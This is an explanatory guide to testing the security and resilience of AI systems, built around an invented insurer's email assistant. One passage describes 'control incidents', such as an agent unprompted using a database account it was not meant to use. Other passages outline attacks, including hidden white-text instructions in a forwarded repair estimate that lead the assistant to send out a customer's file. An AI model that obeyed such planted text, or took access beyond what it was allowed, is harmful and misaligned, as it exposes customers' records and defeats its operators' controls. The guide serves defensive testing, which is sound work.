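# Testing and Evaluating the Security and Resilience of AI Systems: Criteria, Test Plans and Risk Thresholds

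## What TEVV, security and resilience mean for an AI system

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is how an organisation gathers evidence on whether a system meets its stated objectives. Medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy have their own standards for this work, and some of the vocabulary used for AI comes from outside the field. The objectives here are security, which roughly means withstanding attack, and resilience. A resilient system, roughly, keeps working when something goes wrong, fails safely when it cannot, and recovers.

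For an AI system, nobody can settle either question by proof. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. The evidence therefore has to come largely from testing the system, and it becomes outdated when someone finds a new attack that defeats a defence.

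Most of the terms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. Since autumn 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI", and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, uses the center's new name.

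The example throughout is an invented insurer that has licensed a language model from a vendor and built an assistant on it. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up policy records and sends replies. Before using it with real customers, the insurer wants to know whether the assistant is secure and resilient enough.

### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a July 2025 proposal for an international standard on TEVV, treats evaluation as the broad concept. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods of evaluation. Under this scheme, the four terms are not four stages of one process, though people easily take them for that.

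NIST uses "evaluate" to mean determining whether, or how far, a target meets a set of criteria, using a clear, documented method. The result may be a number or a judgement in words. NIST's examples are a company comparing software vendors to find the best one for its needs and an assessor checking whether an AI system conforms to a standard. A security evaluation of the insurer's assistant might include a review of the vendor's documents, interviews with the staff who handle complaints, a check of which accounts can open which records, and a batch of simulated attacks.

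Of these, only the simulated attacks are testing. NIST reserves that word for determining measurable characteristics by a "specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable, and relevant procedure". The insurer's testers might write a set of emails containing malicious instructions, send each one to the assistant a fixed number of times and count how often it follows the instructions. A second team using the same emails and settings should get a similar count, though not necessarily an identical one, because a language model can answer the same email differently each time. An interview with a claims handler may reveal a weakness that no prepared email would have reached, but it isn't repeatable in this strict sense, so it counts as evaluation but not as testing.

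Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the requirements its developers worked from. Validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, and the difference between them matters for security. Suppose the insurer's specification states that the assistant may disclose a policy only to the email address on file for that policy's holder. The developers build this, and the assistant passes verification because in every check it discloses a record only when the sender's address matches. But a sender's address is easy to forge unless the mail system authenticates it. If the insurer's system does not, and the assistant answers to whatever reply address the email carries, a stranger can obtain a customer's records from an assistant that meets its specification.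 Validation should catch this, because the insurer needs its customers' records to stay private and an address match does not guarantee that.

Testers can use the same batch of test emails for verification, by comparing the count with the specification, or for validation, by comparing it with what the business needs to run the assistant safely. This is one reason not to treat the four TEVV terms as a sequence.

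Verification and validation also depend on knowledge that different parties hold. NIST observes that validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the particular organisation's requirements. A model's developer knows how it made the model but is unlikely to know what resellers and end users do with it, while the end user knows the job but lacks the developer's technical insight. The insurer's vendor can therefore verify its model against its own specification, but it cannot validate the email assistant, which it probably doesn't know exists. Only the insurer can do that, so an insurer that files the vendor's safety report under "validation" has not validated the assistant.

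Two terms can confuse newcomers. In machine learning, "test data" commonly means examples that developers held back from training. Running a model on them does not necessarily test its security or any other objective the organisation has set. "Red teaming" refers to simulated attack, but NIST complains that people in AI use the term in ways that conflict with one another and with its use in other fields. A contract that promises "red teaming" without specifying what it involves therefore guarantees very little.

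None of these definitions is an agreed standard for AI yet. NIST's project page lists the TEVV text as a draft outline, the stage before a full draft. NIST intends to pass the eventual draft to the US committee that contributes to the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, and expects to have no more influence after that than a typical contributor. The definitions of verification and validation will probably be kept, given their source. Anyone writing a contract or test report today would still do well to define each term in it. NIST has since drafted a four-stage method for building evaluations, the TEVV-Athlon, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

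### Security and resilience

The usual reference for "security" and "resilience" is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. These three terms are long established in computer security and apply readily to the insurer's assistant. Confidentiality fails if the assistant sends one customer's policy to another. Integrity fails if an outsider can get it to tell a policyholder that her cover has lapsed when it has not. Availability fails if someone can keep the assistant so busy that customers get no answers.

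Under the same framework, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, and can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function afterwards. These events and changes need not involve an attacker. For example, a storm may bring in more claims overnight than the assistant can process, or the vendor may retire the model version that the insurer tested.

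The policy database may also go down. A resilient assistant then tells the customer that a person will reply, and forwards the email to that person. A less resilient one may keep answering with made-up policy terms. An ordinary program that lost its database would most likely return an error, which is annoying but fairly safe. A language model can produce a fluent reply without the facts, so continuing to answer can be the worst outcome, and a test that only checks whether replies still go out would count it as a success.

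The two properties overlap. NIST treats resilience as part of security, along with measures for avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks. One example test in NIST's outline is to present an AI system with many queries at once and assess its performance under load. The insurer would learn something about both resilience and security from this test, because a surge of messages could follow a storm or come from a saboteur.

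An AI system can also fail without an attacker or an outside event. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a "control incident" when an agent (an AI system that can act on its own towards a goal) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary ordered the actions. If the insurer's assistant found one database account blocked and, unprompted, used another that it was not meant to use, that could well qualify. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and an email assistant is at the low end of that range. Still, an insurer that tests only against attackers would not look for such behaviour, and the measures for stopping it (monitoring, a way to shut the assistant off, a check before restarting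 it) are much the same as those that resilience requires anyway.

Both definitions refer to a "system", which includes more than the model. NIST warns in the outline that if an organisation treats system security as only the security of the model, its findings will not reflect system security, because they leave out areas such as infrastructure. The insurer's model might refuse every malicious instruction the testers devise, but the system is still insecure if the account the assistant uses to reach the database can also open the personnel files, or if the assistant's logs hold full copies of customers' letters on a badly protected server. Testing the model will not reveal either of these flaws.

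### MEASURE 2.7 and the draft successor framework

NIST divides the AI Risk Management Framework into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides each function into outcomes that an organisation should be able to demonstrate. The organisation establishes the context and identifies the risks under Map, and assesses them under Measure. The outcome for this subject, MEASURE 2.7, requires that "AI system security and resilience – as identified in the MAP function" be "evaluated and documented".

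The reference to Map in MEASURE 2.7 means the organisation should already have worked out which security and resilience concerns apply to this system in this setting, so running a generic list of attacks against a generic chatbot would not be enough. "Evaluated" is the broad term in NIST's later scheme, and it allows interviews and document reviews as well as tests. "Documented" means somebody else can check the work. Because the outcome specifies no method or passing score, two insurers could both report achieving it even if one had spent an afternoon on the evaluation and the other six months, and even if one had found its assistant highly vulnerable to attack. A customer or auditor who hears that a company "meets 2.7" should therefore ask to see the documents.

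The framework is voluntary and NIST does not enforce it, though a regulator or business partner can ask for it in a rule or contract. It also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comment. The emblem in the announcement still shows the four functions under their old names, but the number or wording of outcomes within a function can change between versions, and the draft can change again before it becomes final. An organisation that cites MEASURE 2.7 in a test plan should therefore specify version 1.0 and compare the outcome with its counterpart in the draft before relying on it for work that will continue over the next few years.

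### The main classes of attack

NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the latest final version. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a separate index of them. This focus is relevant to the insurer, whose assistant counts as an agent because it looks things up and sends messages.

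Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy here covers most of what security engineers would call confidentiality. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's limits on harmful uses of the model. One technique can serve several of these aims, so the classes below describe only how an attack works.

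In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The altered input often looks much the same to a person. Well-known cases involve images, such as stop signs that a vision model classifies as speed limit signs. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, and leave it out of their index for generative AI. The insurer can still face evasion if it puts a classifier in front of the assistant to filter out suspicious emails, because an attacker can reword an email until the filter lets it through.

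Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. The backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing because the testers do not know the pattern. Further training the insurer's assistant on old customer correspondence could expose it to poisoning, because outsiders wrote half of that correspondence.

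Extraction attacks get information out of a finished model. By querying the model, an attacker may recover pieces of its training data, establish whether a certain person's record was in that data, or learn enough about the model to copy parts of it. The training on old correspondence would expose the insurer here too, because the model may repeat private details it has memorised to a stranger. An assistant that looks records up when it needs them, and was never trained on them, avoids this leak, but it can still reveal a record it has just looked up.

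In direct prompt injection, the person using the system writes something that leads the model to set aside the instructions of the organisation running it, such as a long and plausible story about why the usual rules do not apply. In hijacking, which NIST's taxonomy lists as indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads while working, and the agent follows them. The person who assigned the agent its task may not know this is happening.

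At the insurer, both of these arrive through the inbox. A customer who argues with the assistant to see a neighbour's policy is attempting direct prompt injection. A repair shop's estimate, which an honest customer forwards with a claim, may contain an instruction in white type to send the customer's file to an outside address, and that would be hijacking. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy alike, and this example shows why, since the hidden instruction could also make the assistant misstate the cover or repeat the same lookup endlessly. Hijacking is probably the most serious class on the list for this assistant, which must read text from strangers to do its job, can open private records and can send messages outside the company. An attacker therefore needs no password and no access to the insurer's machines.

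Supply-chain compromise occurs when an attacker tampers with something the organisation obtains from others, such as a model, a software library or a dataset. Vassilev and colleagues mention malicious code that suppliers of model technology may add to a model, and they also list model poisoning under this heading. A poisoned model from a vendor therefore belongs to two classes, poisoning for what the attacker did and supply-chain compromise for where it happened. The insurer did not make its model and probably cannot inspect it, so it depends on the vendor's evidence and whatever its own tests reveal.

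All of these exploit how AI systems learn from data and respond to it, or enter through the components people use to build them. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies, though they note that many AI systems are open to both. They also exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A test plan that copied its headings from their taxonomy would therefore miss an attack that uses a stolen administrator password, as well as most of resilience.

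### Risk tolerance and residual risk

Once the insurer knows how its assistant fails, it still has to decide whether the failures matter enough to stop the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens something, together with how severe the outcome would be. An attack that works half the time but only makes the assistant sign off with the wrong name carries less risk than one that rarely works but empties the customer database.

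Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in order to reach its objectives. NIST declines to set it in the AI Risk Management Framework, and Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation either, because they say it depends heavily on the application and the context. This doesn't help a reader who wants a number, but a general framework could probably do little else. The same rate of wrong replies might be tolerable in an assistant that gives out office opening hours and indefensible in one that tells people whether their house is insured. Data protection law and its regulator limit the risk the insurer may accept. Within those limits, its management decides, and the testers will eventually need that decision in the form of thresholds that a result can meet or fail.

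Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose the insurer has a member of staff approve every reply that contains personal data. This lowers the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it, because a tired reviewer will sometimes approve a reply that should have been blocked. The organisation should compare this remaining risk with its tolerance, so testers who want to inform that decision should attack the assistant with its safeguards switched on. Testing the model without safeguards can help explain why an attack works, but it doesn't measure the residual risk of the system customers will use.

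The insurer also inherits the residual risk left after the model vendor's safeguards, and the insurer's own residual risk falls partly on customers, who had no say in either company's risk tolerance. Under the framework's MANAGE 1.4 outcome, an organisation should document the residual risks to both those who acquire its AI system and its end users. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for this document before designing its own tests, and should expect to write one itself.

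## What a testing tool can show and what the organisation must decide

The insurer can use free software for much of the attack testing. A testing tool sends prepared or generated attacks to a model or system and scores the responses, and an engineer could probably install one and have figures within a day. The insurer needs those figures, but it also has to make several decisions that the software does not make, and these are easy to forget when the report is clean.

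### What goes in and what comes out

NVIDIA's garak is the nearest thing to an off-the-shelf scanner. The user chooses a target and, optionally, which probes to run. Each probe sends prompts written to make the target fail in a particular way, and a detector checks each response for that failure. NVIDIA advertises more than 190 probes for version 0.18.0 (*garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*). They cover prompt injection and data leakage, but also misinformation and toxic language, which may worry the insurer but are not security problems.

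By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. The result for a probe is a fraction such as 840/840, which means all 840 responses seemed acceptable. If any response fails, garak marks the row FAIL and gives the failure rate. It also saves a full record of the run and a separate log of the attacks that worked.

That log is worth reading because the overall score doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. At five responses per prompt, 840 responses come from 168 prompts. A score of 823/840 would be a failure rate of about 2%, but the 17 failures might come from 17 prompts that each worked once, or from four that worked nearly every time. The four reliable prompts would be much more useful to an attacker.

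Microsoft's *PyRIT*, at version 1.2.1 in early December 2026, is more of a kit for building attacks, though it also includes a ready-made scanner. The tester sets an objective, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's policy, and picks an attack strategy and a scorer. In a multi-turn attack, the software continues the conversation and stops as soon as the scorer marks the objective as achieved. The tester gets the conversations and an outcome for each attack. Microsoft (2025) also offers a hosted service that uses PyRIT's attack strategies and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

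The scorer is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT's scorers sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and sometimes missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words. Microsoft's team and outside experts then graded several hundred prompt-response pairs by hand so that users could compare a scorer with human judgement. An attack success rate from such a tool therefore depends partly on the scorer, and the insurer should grade a sample of its own results by hand before relying on the rate.

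The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating language models rather than an attack scanner. The tester supplies a dataset of inputs with expected answers or grading guidance, a "solver" that puts each input to the model or agent, and a scorer. Inspect returns scores and a detailed log, and what it measures depends on the dataset. For hijacking, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* supplies a ready-made set of tests, adapted from one that researchers at ETH Zurich built. The U.S. institute, a forerunner of NIST's present center, removed some low-quality tasks and added new ones in which the attacker tries to extract data in bulk. A run of the older set would have revealed little about bulk extraction, which is probably what an insurer with a large customer database fears most.

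These tools change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. One of them fixed two scorers that had awarded a perfect score whenever the expected answer reduced to an empty string. If a report omits the tool's version, later readers cannot tell whether such a bug affected the results.

NIST's *Dioptra*, at version 1.1.0, is a platform for running and tracking experiments. It suits comparisons because the tester can swap attacks, defences, models and datasets in and out, and it saves a snapshot of each set-up so that someone else can repeat the experiment. The insurer might use it to compare two filters for suspicious emails. The main example on NIST's *Motivation* page comes from predictive AI and covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on image classifiers. NIST describes Dioptra as supporting the Measure function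 of its AI Risk Management Framework, which fairly describes all four tools. The organisation remains responsible for the other three functions.

### What the output leaves open

A tool tests whatever the engineer connects it to. Both garak and PyRIT can attack a bare model or a complete application, and the results look much the same either way. An assistant that crashed halfway through the run may also appear very safe, because a detector that searches responses for forbidden text will find none in an empty response.

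Even when garak is connected to the complete assistant, it can miss damage that happens outside the responses its detectors check. A hijacked assistant could send a customer's file to an outside address and then write a polite reply about the claim. To catch this, the insurer's testers would have to record outgoing mail and database lookups during the test and score those as well.

The insurer must also judge whether the test simulated a realistic attacker. Anyone can download garak's probes, including developers who train models to resist them. A fraudster seeking policy records would write something that looks like a repair estimate, see how the system responds and try again. Attacks refined against a particular system tend to succeed more often than a fixed list. Some of garak's probes and PyRIT's attacks also adapt to the target's answers, but neither tool can determine whether the insurer's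 likely attacker is a bored policyholder, a criminal group or a former employee who remembers the claims templates.

The output also does not establish how serious a successful attack would be. PyRIT has no severity field, so DefectDojo, software that collects findings from many security tools, assigns a severity when it imports PyRIT's results. It rates every successful attack "High", so somebody has to correct the ratings to separate trivial successes from ruinous ones. DefectDojo also leaves out failed attacks. That makes sense for a list of things to fix, but a manager who sees only that list cannot calculate the success rate.

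The insurer also has to decide what rate of bad responses is acceptable. garak's rule that one bad response makes a FAIL is a convention of the software. It would be too strict for some harmless lapses, and a pass can still be too lenient if the run was small. Someone then has to accept the risk that remains. That person shouldn't be the engineer who ran the scan, who usually has no authority to expose the company to a data protection fine or to delay an announced launch.

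### The same 2% in two assistants

Suppose that 2% of hijacking attempts succeed, an invented figure, and that the insurer is considering two versions of its assistant.

One version reads the email, looks up the policy and drafts a reply, but a claims handler checks and sends it. Out of 1,000 malicious emails, about 20 produce a bad draft, perhaps with a stranger's address in the copy line or a false statement about cover. A bad draft can harm someone only if the handler misses the problem. Handlers will miss some, but management could reasonably tolerate that, because each miss affects one reply and the insurer can estimate how many they miss by slipping bad drafts into their queue.

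The other version sends its replies itself and can attach customer records. About 20 of the same 1,000 emails now get the attacker a customer's file, which the insurer cannot get back. The attacker also decides how many emails to send. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 51% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100. Emails cost almost nothing, so a patient attacker will very probably get a file, and if one success can release many records, the attacker may need only one. A sensible insurer would be very unlikely to tolerate this risk.

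The tool prints 2% in both cases. Removing the permission to send may also be easier than reducing the rate to a tolerable level.

### Testing only the model

In NIST's example, an organisation equates system security with model security. It makes this mistake when it turns its objective into something it can measure. "The system is secure" is too vague to test, so somebody replaces it with a narrower statement, such as "the model refuses malicious instructions". The testers may then do their work properly and report accurate results, but they have tested only the narrower statement, which leaves out the infrastructure.

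The tools make this mistake easy. The simplest garak command needs little more than a model's type and name, so an engineer at the insurer could scan the vendor's model without involving the assistant. The result could overstate the risk, because the assistant's email filter might stop attacks that fool the bare model, or understate it, because the assistant's database access can turn an otherwise harmless lapse into a leak. Published guidance often has the same focus. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of national AI institutes, devotes its best-practice document to automated evaluations of models. That is a legitimate subject, but an insurer that followed the document exactly would still not have examined who can read the assistant's logs.

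NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes building each assessment from the organisation's own objectives, so that the organisation chooses tests based on what it needs to know rather than on what a tool includes. The table compares the two kinds of assessment.

| | Tool-level assessment | Organisational TEVV |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often do these attacks succeed against this target? | Is this system secure and resilient enough for this use? |
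| Object | The model or application the tester connected | The assistant with its permissions, data stores, staff and fallback arrangements |
| Standard of success | The detector's or scorer's rule | Criteria and thresholds that management approved before testing |
| Product | Rates, transcripts and a log of successful attacks | A documented decision, including the residual risk |
| Owner | The engineer who runs the tool | The manager who answers for the assistant's use |

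### Whether AI needs its own testing process

Much of the right-hand column will look familiar to anyone who has released safety-critical software. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue that this is exactly where AI evaluation belongs. They place red teaming inside AI TEVV, and AI TEVV inside the software TEVV that engineers have practised for more than four decades. (They define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, so on their definition the insurer's own staff could not do it.)

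They argue by answering three claims that AI is different. The first is that AI brings new safety risks. They reply with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, often unpredictably. The second claim is that AI has to cope with unfamiliar situations. They reply that automatic braking software also has to handle slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI is probabilistic. They reply that ordinary software is unpredictable too, citing Rice's theorem and a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that let an attacker take control of the machine through a change of one or a few bytes.

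The first two replies are convincing, but the third is weaker. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property of behaviour. It doesn't make programs random, and engineers do prove things about individual programs. With most ordinary bugs, engineers can replay the input that triggers the fault to check that a patch works. Race conditions are an exception, as Spring and Bawa point out, but they are notorious among engineers for that reason. With a language model, the same input routinely produces different results. A hidden instruction may hijack the insurer's assistant once and then fail four times, so one clean run after a fix is very weak evidence that the fix works.

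NIST's outline adds a second difficulty. Software engineers normally test the parts of a system separately and then test how they fit together. NIST considers this hard for many AI systems because a model's unpredictable behaviour makes its effect on the parts around it difficult to reason about, and because the parts often influence one another in a network without clean layers. The insurer can test its database lookup alone, but it needs a model to test the assistant's written instructions. If the vendor updates the model, the assistant may treat the same instructions differently even if the insurer's code is unchanged. Evaluators must often settle for probabilistic findings, and NIST notes that these have their own problems, such as the difficulty of choosing a sample that supports a general conclusion.

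The two agencies disagree less than this suggests. Spring and Bawa concede that AI requires "some adaptation" and confine their claim to strategy and operations, while NIST wants its standard to work alongside existing ISO/IEC standards on testing. The insurer should probably keep one process, with the same bug tracker and the same sign-off before release, but change the tests within it by making many attempts instead of one and retesting the whole assistant after any part changes. CISA's position also has a practical advantage, because penetration testers and the people who check server configurations already look for over-privileged accounts and exposed logs, which a model-only test misses, and a separate AI team might never speak to them.

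### If a small organisation can only run a tool

A broker with eight staff might object that all this suits companies with a risk department, and that it can run garak and no more. The objection has some force. NIST plans guidance for organisations with limited budgets and skills, but in the outline this amounts to a list of topics. Still, the broker can't avoid the decisions by leaving them out. If nobody chooses an acceptable rate before launch, the broker has accepted whatever rate the scan happened to find. At a minimum it has to decide:

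1. What to test. This should be a copy of the assistant as customers will meet it, with the same permissions and with fake records.
2. Which outcomes the business could not bear, such as one customer's records reaching somebody else. Two or three are enough to begin with.
3. What result would stop the launch. The broker should write this down before the first run, while nobody yet has a number to defend.
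4. Who accepts the remaining risk, by name, and who can switch the assistant off.
5. What would trigger another test, for instance a new model version or a new permission.

The owner and one technical colleague could settle these questions in an afternoon and fit the answers on a page, but the answers don't make up for missing expertise. The broker's scan will reveal little about what an attacker could do after studying the assistant for a week, so the broker should assume that such an attacker would do better than the scan, and limit what the assistant can do. If the broker can't test whether the assistant can safely send records, it can let the assistant write drafts and have a person send them.

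## Setting the scope and writing the criteria

The broker's five decisions fit on a page, but the insurer needs a fuller version before anyone designs a test. It has more to lose because its assistant sends replies itself and can attach customer records. The insurer can write its version in five steps: draw the system boundary, list the assets and the outcomes it could not accept, describe the attacker, collect its obligations, and write the criteria. A criterion is a property the system must have, stated so that evidence can show whether it holds. Criteria come last because most of them refer to a system, an outcome and an attacker. If the insurer has not defined these, the testers will define them as they go.

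### Drawing the system boundary

The boundary determines which parts of the system the evaluation covers. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit MITRE, divides an AI-enabled system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing power and storage), the platform (application software, AI software and operating system), the model, and the data that developers use to train and tune it. It treats the four as a complete set, so an organisation has to address every risk in at least one of them.

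That is a good first check, but it is coarse for an agent. Hijacking attacks can arrive in the emails that the insurer's assistant reads, which are neither training nor tuning data. The list also has no separate element for people or suppliers, so a longer one suits the insurer better.

| Part | At the insurer | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's language model, in a named version with named settings | The vendor |
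| Prompts | The standing instructions and the template that surrounds each email | The insurer's developers |
| Retrieved data | Emails, attachments, policy records and notes on claims | Anyone with an email address, and claims staff |
| Tools | Looking up records, sending mail, forwarding an email to a person | The insurer's developers |
| Permissions | What the assistant's accounts can open, and where it can send mail | Administrators |
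| People | Claims handlers who take over difficult emails, staff who read the logs | Their managers |
| Suppliers | The model vendor, the hosting company, the makers of the email filter and software libraries | The suppliers |

The last column shows where outsiders can get text into the system. Claims notes are easy to overlook here. If a handler pastes a paragraph from a customer's letter into the notes, the assistant may read an attacker's words months later from a database that everyone regards as internal. The draft European security standard for AI, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), would class this as data poisoning as well as indirect prompt injection, because its definition of poisoning extends to data that a system retrieves while it is running. (CEN and CENELEC are two of Europe's standards bodies.)

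The insurer can check the list by following one email from arrival to reply and writing down every program, account and person that handles it. If the vendor hosts the model, the email leaves the company, but the vendor's servers still belong inside the boundary. The insurer probably has no right to attack those servers, so its evidence about them will be documents and contract terms. It helps to mark each part as tested, inspected or assumed, and to name somebody responsible for each assumption. For example, the insurer may assume that the mail system authenticates senders. If it doesn't, the insurer's results about who can obtain a record may be worthless.

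In its guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, the US Department of Defense, or DoD (2025), uses "inheritance" to mean protection that a model gets from the infrastructure beneath it. The insurer's assistant inherits disk encryption and staff logins from the company's infrastructure, and the testers don't need to examine these again if someone has confirmed that they cover the assistant. The testers do need to examine a log server that the security team last reviewed before the assistant existed, because that review couldn't have confirmed that the server covers it.

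The scope also needs to record version numbers for the model and its configuration. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard defines "configuration" to include system prompts, parameters and the settings that connect a model to other software, because these all affect how the model behaves. If a developer rewrites the system prompt the day after the test, the insurer is running a system it has not tested, even though the model is the same.

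### Listing assets and unacceptable outcomes

An asset is anything whose loss, alteration or unavailability would harm the insurer. The list should include customer records, the accuracy of what the assistant tells people about their cover, the service itself, the logs and the mail account. The customer records include bank details and medical reports from injury claims. The mail account is easy to overlook, but a fraudster could use it to send payment requests from the insurer's real address.

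The model becomes an asset too if the insurer trains it further on old customer letters. When a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, Kressel and colleagues advise treating it as sensitive itself, so the insurer would have to guard the model as carefully as the letters.

The next job is to turn the assets into events that somebody could observe. "Reputational damage" and "the model misbehaves" are too vague, because testers can't tell from a log whether they have happened. The insurer's list might run as follows, with the gravest first:

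1. A hijacked assistant sends customer records to an outsider.
2. The assistant sends customers false payment instructions that an attacker wrote.
3. The assistant tells a policyholder that she is covered when she is not, or the reverse, because an outsider got it to do so.
4. A customer talks the assistant into disclosing somebody else's policy.
5. An attacker keeps the assistant so busy that genuine customers get no answer.

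The first is the most serious because the loss is irreversible and may affect many customers at once. The order of the others is debatable, and a motor insurer might rank them differently from a health insurer. Management should approve the ranking, since the testers will spend most of their effort on the highest-ranked items.

The list will go out of date as the assistant is used for new tasks. DoD recommends that system owners review the information a system produces, at least whenever they renew its authorisation, to check whether the system now handles new types of data or belongs in a different impact category. An assistant that first answered questions about home insurance and now summarises medical reports would need a new list, even if its code had not changed.

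### Describing the attacker

A test result depends heavily on which kind of attacker the testers imitate. A description of that attacker needs four parts: goal, knowledge, access and number of tries.

MITRE's free public catalogue, ATLAS, helps with the first three. It lists tactics, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration, and under each the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE draws the entries from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and researchers. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. The insurer's team can go through ATLAS entry by entry, ask whether someone in the attacker's position could use the technique on this assistant, and record the answer with a reason. A typical record would be "poisoning of training data: not tested, because we do not train the model; see the criterion for suppliers".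 A later reviewer can then see whether the team considered a technique or missed it.

A catalogue alone is not enough, though. DoD relies heavily on ATLAS but says only that it covers important parts of the attack surface. Kressel and colleagues concede that nobody can know every hostile action in advance, and note that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks. An insurer also can't learn from ATLAS which techniques a real fraudster would try, or how often.

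For the gravest outcome, the insurer might describe the attacker like this:

- Goal: to obtain the records of any customers, in any quantity.
- Knowledge: the attacker has had replies from the assistant, knows what a repair estimate looks like and has read the assistant's standing instructions.
- Access: the attacker can send emails and attachments from any address and can get an honest customer to forward a document, but has no login and no contact inside the company.
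- Tries: N emails, with the attacker free to change the attack after each reply.

It is prudent to assume that the attacker has read the instructions, though some managers will think this unfair. Instructions leak, former employees remember them, and engineers have long preferred not to let a system's security depend on keeping its design secret. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a separate clause on assumptions about attacker knowledge, which suggests that these assumptions can strongly affect the result. An insurer that also wants to know how well an uninformed stranger would do can run the same attacks without knowledge of the instructions and report the two results separately.

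N is usually chosen with too little care. The insurer may choose a small number only if something in the system enforces it, such as an alert that prompts a person to investigate after a certain number of suspicious emails. A limit per sender does not count, because the attacker can use a new address for each email. If nothing limits the attacker, N is only the size of the test budget, and the description should state this so that nobody mistakes N for a limit on the attacker.

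Other outcomes need to be tested against different attackers. A customer who wants to see a neighbour's policy has a genuine account and will probably give up after a few emails, whereas someone trying to stop the service may send thousands and doesn't care what the replies contain.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some criteria come from outside the company, from laws, contracts and standards. The most direct legal provision on AI security is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and no provider has to comply with it yet.

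The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The legislators explained that the supporting standards were late and many national authorities were not in place, so keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much.

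A high-risk system that is already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Lawyers could argue over whether a new model version from the vendor is a significant change, so a company that expects its vendor to replace the model every year would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

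The insurer's assistant may not be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists certain uses that control access to essential private and public services as high-risk, and Annex III as adopted in 2024 includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about existing home policies is probably not covered, but it very likely would be if it helped to set health premiums. The insurer should therefore have a lawyer confirm the classification and should review it whenever the assistant gets a new task.

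If the assistant were high-risk, the insurer could not leave compliance with Article 15 to its vendor. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer built the assistant and runs it under its own brand, so it would be the provider even though another company made the model.

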